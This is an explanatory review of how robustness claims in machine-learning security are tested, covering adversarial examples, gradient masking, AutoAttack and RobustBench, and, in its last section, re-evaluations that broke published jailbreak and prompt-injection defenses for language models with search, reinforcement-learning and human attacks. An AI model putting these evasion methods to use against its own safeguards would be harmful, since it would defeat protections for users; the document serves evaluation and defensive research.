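# The reliability of published results in machine-learning security, and what active tests add

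## What a robustness claim says and why it is hard to test

Machine-learning security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems that learn their behavior from data. Much of the research is on attacks that cause misbehavior in learned models, such as image classifiers, speech recognizers and chatbots, and on defenses against those attacks. Other work uses learned models as security tools, for instance to detect malware, phishing pages or network intrusions. The two overlap, since a learned malware detector is itself a model that malware authors want to fool. The main subject here is attacks on models and defenses against them.

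*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. For models that classify or predict, it distinguishes evasion (altering the inputs of a finished model), poisoning (tampering with its training) and attacks on privacy (extracting information about the training data or the model). Most of the vocabulary for judging a defense comes from work on evasion. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses against evasion, but according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), only a handful have lived up to their claims.

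### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An altered photograph typically looks the same to a person, but the classifier may label it as something unrelated. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed how to compute such inputs for neural networks, and Battista Biggio and colleagues did so independently.

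A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may change, because no defense can hold against an attacker who may do anything. For example, an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog will get the answer "dog", but that is not a failure of the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and point out that without a threat model, a defense claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

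The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. With a malware detector, the attacker usually wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has little use for the reverse.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by distance. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep

max over all pixel values i of |x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε

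The set of all images that satisfy this is the epsilon-ball around x. A digital image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual bound is 8/255, so the attacker may change every value in the image, each by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this bound for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and it is still in use for that collection. Although each change is small, the ball around a single photograph contains up to about 10^3,780 images, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each) and each number can take up to 17 values within the bound.

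A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

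The epsilon-ball is convenient to study, but few people in the field would defend it as a realistic model of attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing anything like an optimal perturbation. Researchers usually justify studying the ball by arguing that a model that fails against the small, well-defined changes inside it will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. Robustness to these changes is necessary for broader security but falls well short of guaranteeing it.

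### Measuring robust accuracy

A paper on a defense normally reports two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after one. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that clean accuracy averaged 87.49% and robust accuracy averaged 53.44% across 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 bound.

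The attack behind many such figures is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack of its type. It needs white-box access, because it relies on the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. PGD usually starts from a random point in the epsilon-ball and repeats one update:

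x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the model's loss. Proj then moves any value outside the epsilon-ball back to its edge. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker runs the model on the result and checks whether the answer has changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and cruder, takes a single large step.

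### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

An image is robust if the model gives the right answer at every point in the epsilon-ball around it, and a model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. A defense claim therefore covers every point in the ball, but an experiment tests only a few of them. Twenty steps of PGD test about twenty of the 10^3,780 points in a ball.

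If one of the candidates fools the model, the matter is settled for that image, and anyone can confirm it by measuring the distance and running the model again. If none does, the image goes into the table as a success for the defense, although an adversarial example may sit somewhere the attack never looked. The errors all run in one direction, and so

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured with any attack

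Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 test photographs correctly when they are unaltered. An attack fools it on 400 of them, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The experiment shows that at least 400 photographs have an adversarial example within the bound. For the other 600, it shows only that one attack, with one choice of settings, failed to find one. True robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%.

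Then someone runs a better attack on the same model and fools it on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Measured robust accuracy is now 5%. The model hasn't changed, so its true robust accuracy was never above 5%. The original 60% was a correct upper bound but a badly wrong description of the model. The new figure is also only an upper bound, because a still better attack might fool the model on some of the remaining 50 photographs, as this one did on most of the 600 left by the first attack.

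Combining results from several attacks can lower the bound. If the first attack had fooled the model on 20 of those 50 survivors, then 970 photographs would have a known adversarial example and the bound would drop to 3%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise scoring each image by its worst result under any attack, instead of averaging each attack's results over the whole test set and using the strongest attack's average. Upper bounds are also a poor basis for ranking defenses. If one defense scores 60% and another 50%, and nobody knows how close either figure is to the defense's true robustness, the second may well be more robust.

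Real models show the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers with attacks of different strength, all limited to a change of 8 per pixel value:

| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

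Someone who had seen only the second row would have thought the model almost immune. Its developer used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This was one of the sounder defenses of its time, and the drop can be far larger with weaker ones. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced one defense's score from 75% in its original evaluation to below 10%.

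Ordinary accuracy is easier to measure. To learn how often a classifier errs on everyday photographs, a researcher counts its mistakes on a random test set that it has never seen. If it gets 60% of 1,000 images right, its accuracy on all such images very probably lies within 3 percentage points of that figure; with 100,000 images, the margin shrinks to 0.3. The estimate is as likely to be a little high as a little low, and more data improves it. More data doesn't correct for a weak attack, however. Running the first attack of the invented example on a million photographs would again give about 60%, with a smaller margin of sampling error, while the true figure would still be near or below 5%. Uesato and colleagues explain that average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, while the loss measured under a particular attack is biased downward from the worst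 case. They call the gap between the measured and worst-case loss the model's obscurity to that attack.

Random testing does not help either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary who deliberately looks for one may find it quickly.

### What a failed attack means

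When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find an example that exists. The reported number is the same in both cases. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes this problem and a related one in attack papers, where it can be hard to tell whether a new attack succeeded because it is strong or because the researcher implemented the defense badly.

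An attack may be weak because of problems such as too few steps, a poor step size or a bug. Or the defense may have disabled the attack without removing the vulnerability. The best-known case is gradient masking, where the defense makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

A simple example is a defense that rounds every pixel value to one of sixteen evenly spaced levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, so after a thousand steps it is still at its starting point. But the levels are 17 apart, so a permitted change of 8 can push nearly any pixel value over a rounding threshold, which changes the value that reaches the classifier by 17. Gradient masking need not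 be intentional, and a researcher who sees PGD fail may sincerely mistake the failure for robustness.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient, or by replacing that step with a smooth substitute. The attacker can also do without gradients. Uesato and colleagues change the whole image by a small finite amount in random directions and estimate from the differences in the outputs which direction to take. These are adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider the adaptive attack the most important part of any defense paper and think evaluations without one are of very little use, because existing attacks come with settings that their designers tuned on earlier defenses.

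An adaptive attack is still only one attack, so like a standardized attack it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, on every model, and its organizers also invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, a defense added to an existing adversarially trained model, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on that measure. But RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model, and an attack using a substitute gradient lowered MeanSparse's to 73.10%. That removes the apparent gain, and the original model ranks first by lowest recorded accuracy.

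The people who build a defense are normally also the ones who attack it in their paper, so they have to spend weeks trying to break their own result. Vassilev and colleagues note that this work is difficult and slow, and that evaluations suffer for it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. They argue that readers should presume a defense ineffective until the evaluation convinces them otherwise, and that a flaw in the evaluation is reason enough to withhold belief, even if nobody has yet broken the defense. This is a reason to test the evaluation itself, as active tests do, for instance by planting a weakness and checking whether the attack finds it.

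### Defenses that come with a proof

The defenses discussed so far are empirical, meaning that the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no adversarial example exists within a stated distance. Formal verification produces this proof by analyzing the network's computations over the whole epsilon-ball at once. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most frequent answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer.

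A proof bounds robust accuracy from below, where attacks bound it from above:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

In the invented example, the model still classified 30 of 1,000 photographs correctly after the attacks. If a verification method could prove 10 of those safe, the true robust accuracy would lie between 1% and 3%, and no future attack could reduce the measured accuracy below 1%.

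Empirical work is still necessary because certified guarantees are limited and hard to compute. Formal verification scales badly to large networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues judged in 2022 that certified defenses did not yet reach the robustness of adversarial training. The proofs also hold only for the specific inputs checked, not for new ones, which Carlini and colleagues regard as a real difference from proofs in cryptography. Adversarial training has survived repeated attempts to break it, but it offers no guarantee and lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that clean accuracy was about 7.6 points lower on average for the 8/255 models on CIFAR-10 than for undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

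For language models, even the definitions are uncertain. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that a chatbot should not give harmful instructions in reply to any prompt, so there is no natural epsilon-ball. They add that deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a human or another model. They see little hope of principled guarantees under these conditions, and they report that attacks written by people still outperform automated search. Papers in this area usually give an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that succeed. This reverses the direction of the bound, so if the judging is sound, a low ASR is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

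## Re-evaluations of image-classifier defenses

Most of what researchers know about the gap between reported and true robustness comes from attacking other people's defenses. Three papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, each attacked a batch of defenses, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three. Since 2020, researchers have done part of this testing with standardized attacks that run the same way on every model.

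### Ten detectors

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Some methods trained a second network to tell altered images from natural ones, while others looked for statistical traces of tampering or checked how blurring an image affected the classifier's output.

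Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six were much less effective than originally reported, even when the attacker did not know about the detector and simply ran a strong existing attack on the classifier. Against an attacker who knew everything, five detectors gave no protection and three gave a little. The other two helped only on simple data such as MNIST, which consists of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

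Grosse and colleagues built one of the detectors by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and retraining it with adversarial examples labeled as that class. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner computed on the original ten-class network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, where it also had to avoid the eleventh class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images grew by only about 10%. The detector had learned to recognize the typical results of attacks on the original network, which an attacker can easily avoid producing.

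### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, except for two that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from how the defense is built. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defenses were versions of adversarial training, and their claims held.

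Obfuscated gradients have three causes:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defense contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a calculation that is numerically unstable. The gradient is then missing or wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defense makes random choices, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw says little about the next.
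- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense runs a long chain of computations, for instance by repeatedly cleaning up the image with a generative model before classifying it. The gradient is a product with a factor for every link of the chain, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step that has no useful derivative and f is an ordinary network. Software computes a gradient in two passes, a forward pass from the input to the output and a backward pass from the output to the input. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and puts a smooth function that resembles g into the backward pass. If g only cleans up the image, then g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can simply pretend in the backward pass that g does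 nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Each step's direction is slightly off, so the attack may need more steps, but over many steps the direction is accurate enough. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defense and failed against another.

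For randomized defenses, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker aims at the average output over the defense's random choices and estimates the gradient of that average from n draws t₁, …, tₙ:

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) ≈ (1/n) · [gradient of f(t₁(x)) + … + gradient of f(tₙ(x))]

One defense randomly switches off neurons. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, reduced its accuracy to 0% with ten draws per step and a perturbation bound of about 8/255. Another defense resized and padded images at random. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more of the possible random choices as computationally impossible. An EOT attack of that kind reduced the accuracy to 0%.

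BPDA sometimes also works against defenses that use long chains of computation, because the attacker can skip the chain in the backward pass. It reduced the accuracy under attack of PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attacker can also rewrite the problem in new variables that eliminate the troublesome loop.

Thermometer encoding shows how a masked gradient can also spoil adversarial training. It replaces each color value with a row of on/off digits that fills up like a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly reached 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The 80% should have raised doubts, because the original paper also reported that adversarial examples computed on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with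 full access should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack and then got 30% with BPDA, considerably worse than plain adversarial training. The defense did worse because its developers had trained the model on examples from a weak attack, so it learned to resist little else.

### Adaptive evaluations that fell short

According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether the new evaluations were any good, they attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got around all of them. Most of the defenses added no robustness, since the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline model.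 The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Almost all of these papers included an adaptive attack. But the developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering how the new defense differed. The attacks that later succeeded used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

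The original evaluation of The Odds Are Odd, a detector for adversarial images, used EOT but still overstated the detection rate. The detector adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift more than they do for natural images. Standard PGD makes the model extremely confident in its wrong answer, which makes the altered image easy to detect, and averaging over the noise with EOT doesn't change this. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until the model gave it the same scores as that image. This attack reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to 17%. Combining it with EOT reduced the rate to zero, below the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images.

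### One defense from 50% to 0.16%

k-Winners-Take-All, from ICLR 2020, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, so the loss jumps around and its gradient is useless a short distance away. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound.

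Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the original evaluation ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them from new starting points. Its black-box test computed adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. This kind of attack is often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, but the developers considered it the strongest kind of black-box attack.

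Over 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the plot covered a change of only 0.1%. On a flat stretch, the gradient does not indicate what lies beyond the next jump. So they used 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate the average gradient over a wider neighborhood. After 100 steps of this, accuracy was 0.16%, far below what adversarial training would have achieved without k-Winners-Take-All.

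### AutoAttack

Attacks like this require an expert and a lot of time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy.

Auto-PGD begins with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far.

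The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the probability of the correct class is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A developer can cause this without meaning to, because multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes a model look more confident and changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

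loss = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

One published model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the new loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes to the image and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it directly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because most of them can fail badly on some model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 percentage points worse than the best of the four, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

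Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of the models, they measured lower accuracy than originally reported, and for the other, their result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. They also tested nine configurations of randomized defenses, using expectation over transformation (EOT) in the attack. All nine had lower accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

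The 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at exactly 8/255 fall into two fairly distinct groups. Sixteen changed by less than 6 points, about what one would expect from a somewhat stronger attack on a sound defense. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points, and several ended up close to zero.

AutoAttack also included a version of k-Winners-Take-All, built on a larger network than the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked:

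| Attack on k-Winners-Take-All (clean accuracy 79.28%) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts, plus Auto-PGD | 7.40% |

FAB did not find a single adversarial example. The most effective component was the one that does not use gradients, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack showed without any tuning that the reported figure was far too high, but its figure of 18.50% was still more than twice the figure obtained with a few restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and do not consider it the strongest possible attack.

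### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used benchmark of its kind, ranks models with AutoAttack. Its organizers run the attack themselves and ask for the trained model and a public paper. According to *RobustBench*, an accepted model must in general have nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and classify without running an optimization loop. These rules correspond closely to the three causes of obfuscated gradients. The organizers exclude models that break these rules because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

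Since the experience with k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack has included an automatic check. If Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable.

As of April 2026, a 2024 model led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The best entry from 2018, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, has 44.04% robust accuracy. The best figure rose to 59.53% with a 2019 paper, 66.56% in 2021 and 71.07% in 2023. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training data, and the current leader used 300 million synthetic images. The table lists no paper from after 2024. Four published defenses at the bottom of the table have robust accuracy below 2%.

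CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, is harder. The leading model on RobustBench there has 42.66%.

### Why a standard suite is not enough

Once everybody knows which attack decides the ranking, a defense can rank well by interfering with that attack in particular. This can happen without the developers intending it, because they keep the design changes that raise the score.

MeanSparse, the add-on for adversarially trained models that seemed to improve on the CIFAR-10 leader, appears three times in the two tables. Each time, an attack that combines Auto-PGD with BPDA removed the gain:

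| Model to which MeanSparse was added | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, leading model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The modified model ends up slightly worse than the original in all three cases. The leaderboard's automatic warning failed to flag any of these AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. BPDA had been public for six years when MeanSparse appeared, but someone had to examine the new component and see that BPDA was needed.

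Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An automated suite can still catch many ordinary mistakes. One of the thirteen defenses, which replaced cross-entropy with a different training loss, was also in the AutoAttack study, where AutoAttack alone reduced its accuracy from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. The RobustBench organizers accept that adaptive evaluations cannot be standardized, so they restrict which models are eligible and publish outsiders' better attacks next to their own result. This seems a reasonable division of labor, though it depends on outsiders choosing to attack a given model.

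### Different versions of the same attack

A standard suite also has to work as intended. Researchers usually take their attacks from software libraries, which often contain rewritten versions of the original code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models. The implementations came from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran with their default settings in nearly all cases, and each could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image.

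Their score, called optimality, accounts for all sizes of perturbation. For each model, they plot how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. They draw a second curve using, for every image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An implementation scores 100% if its curve matches this combined one and 0% if it finds nothing in the relevant range. The combined curve is only the best anyone has found, so even a score of 100% would not mean that the attack is mathematically optimal.

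Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in a library called ART when the size of a change was measured as the sum of all changes to the pixel values. When size was measured as the largest change to any pixel value, as in the 8/255 bound, the gap was smaller, at 97.5% against 77.5%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one, and the additional starts used up the permitted passes. The difference might therefore be smaller if more passes were allowed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original code scored 39.1% with the maximum-change measure and another library's version scored 97%, apparently because the two use different loss functions by default.

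Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Crashes get noticed, but an implementation that runs smoothly and finds fewer adversarial examples than it should will make the defense look better. Two papers that both report "Auto-PGD" may therefore not have run equally strong tests. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the same could happen when a company certifies a product as robust.

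### What the counts of broken defenses mean

A successful attack disproves the claim made for that model, because anyone can check the altered images. It does not prove the underlying idea is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that some version of these techniques might improve robustness.

Together, the three batch studies broke 30 of 32 defenses, at least partly. The 32 were not chosen at random, so this 94% failure rate can't be generalized to the literature. The 2017 study covered the earliest papers on one kind of defense. The 2018 study comes closest to an unbiased selection because it included every paper from one conference that met its criteria, but it covered only nine. Even in a random sample, seven failures out of nine would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 40% and 97%.

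Selection is a bigger problem in the 2020 study. Tramèr and colleagues took at most one defense for each idea, so the many variations on adversarial training had little chance of appearing. They also picked k-Winners-Take-All partly because it deliberately masked gradients, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw, and The Odds Are Odd because they thought it rested on a common misconception. But they reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they did not inflate the count of broken defenses by dropping those they could not break.

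What should count as a failure is also unclear. The seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients include Defense-GAN, which still had 55% accuracy after the attack, and a detection method whose developers said they had not meant it as a defense. In the AutoAttack study, 48 of 49 models (98%) did worse than reported, but only 13 (27%) did worse by more than 10 percentage points. That set is broader than the others and includes many forms of adversarial training. It isn't random either, because Croce and Hein needed a trained model or working code, and several of the models came from the same papers.

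The studies do at least show that acceptance at a leading conference was poor evidence that a defense worked, and that by 2020 including an adaptive attack in the paper was not much better evidence.

### Which defenses have held up

Adversarial training is the main defense that has held up under re-evaluation. Athalye and colleagues could not refute it in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered the score of the original model by Mądry and colleagues by only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Newer versions hold most of the top places on the leaderboard, and stronger attacks have barely changed their results. The 2021 leader went from 66.58% to 66.56%. This stability is encouraging, but it shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Many less conventional designs have continued to fail, including two from 2024, SABRE, which filters the image before classification, and "Ensemble everything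 everywhere", which combines predictions from several resolutions.

Certified defenses have held up because their robustness is proven, and for a few models the proven minimum accuracy is close to the accuracy under the best attack. One MNIST model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 93.96%. A small verified CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy between 32.24% and 32.64%. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and its robust accuracy is less than half of what the best adversarially trained model appears to have.

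Even that model fails on more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker may change each color value by up to 3% of the scale. Rando and colleagues describe small perturbations as a toy problem on which progress has still been slow. Deployed systems are also vulnerable to them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with perturbations made by running ordinary PGD on publicly available image models.

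## Re-evaluations of language-model defenses

Much of the research on attacks and defenses has moved from image classifiers to large language models. Most language-model defenses address either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use software tools to do things like send messages or pay bills.

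In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), published at USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated language-model defenses much as earlier batch studies had re-evaluated defenses for image classifiers. They attacked twelve published defenses and got past all of them, in most cases with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the image studies.

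### Old prompts and small budgets

The first of two habits that Nasr and colleagues criticize is testing a defense on a fixed list of malicious prompts from earlier papers. Those prompts worked on an older model when published, but a defense can block all of them by detecting their typical wording. This is somewhat like testing an image classifier only with adversarial examples computed on a different network.

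The second habit is to run a generic attack algorithm with little computing power and no changes for the defense at hand. This is a bigger problem for text than for images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed gradually, and replacing a single word can change the model's behavior unpredictably. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers understandably cut this short, but a failed attack is then very weak evidence that the defense works. Nasr and colleagues think adaptive testing of language-model defenses is in a worse state than adaptive testing of image defenses was a decade ago.

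### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

They chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
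- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instructions probably came from the untrusted text.

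All the attacks repeatedly propose a text, score the result, and keep and revise the best attempts. Gradient methods were the least reliable, and Nasr and colleagues used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model makes five attempts per session and receives the response and a score after each. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrites the promising ones and another grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.

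The fourth kind of search was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which all 40 challenges were beaten. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and shorter successful texts earned more points.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. Their reinforcement-learning attack had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs an agent in simulated settings such as email and travel booking and checks whether it carried out the attacker's task. The search attack raised this to 96%. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained on attacks prepared in advance, whereas the adversarial training that held up for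 images computes new attacks against the model throughout training.

The search results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, allow a more direct comparison:

| Defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro | User tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
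| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Knowing the defense helped the attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a 76% success rate without information about the defense and 95% with a full description of it.

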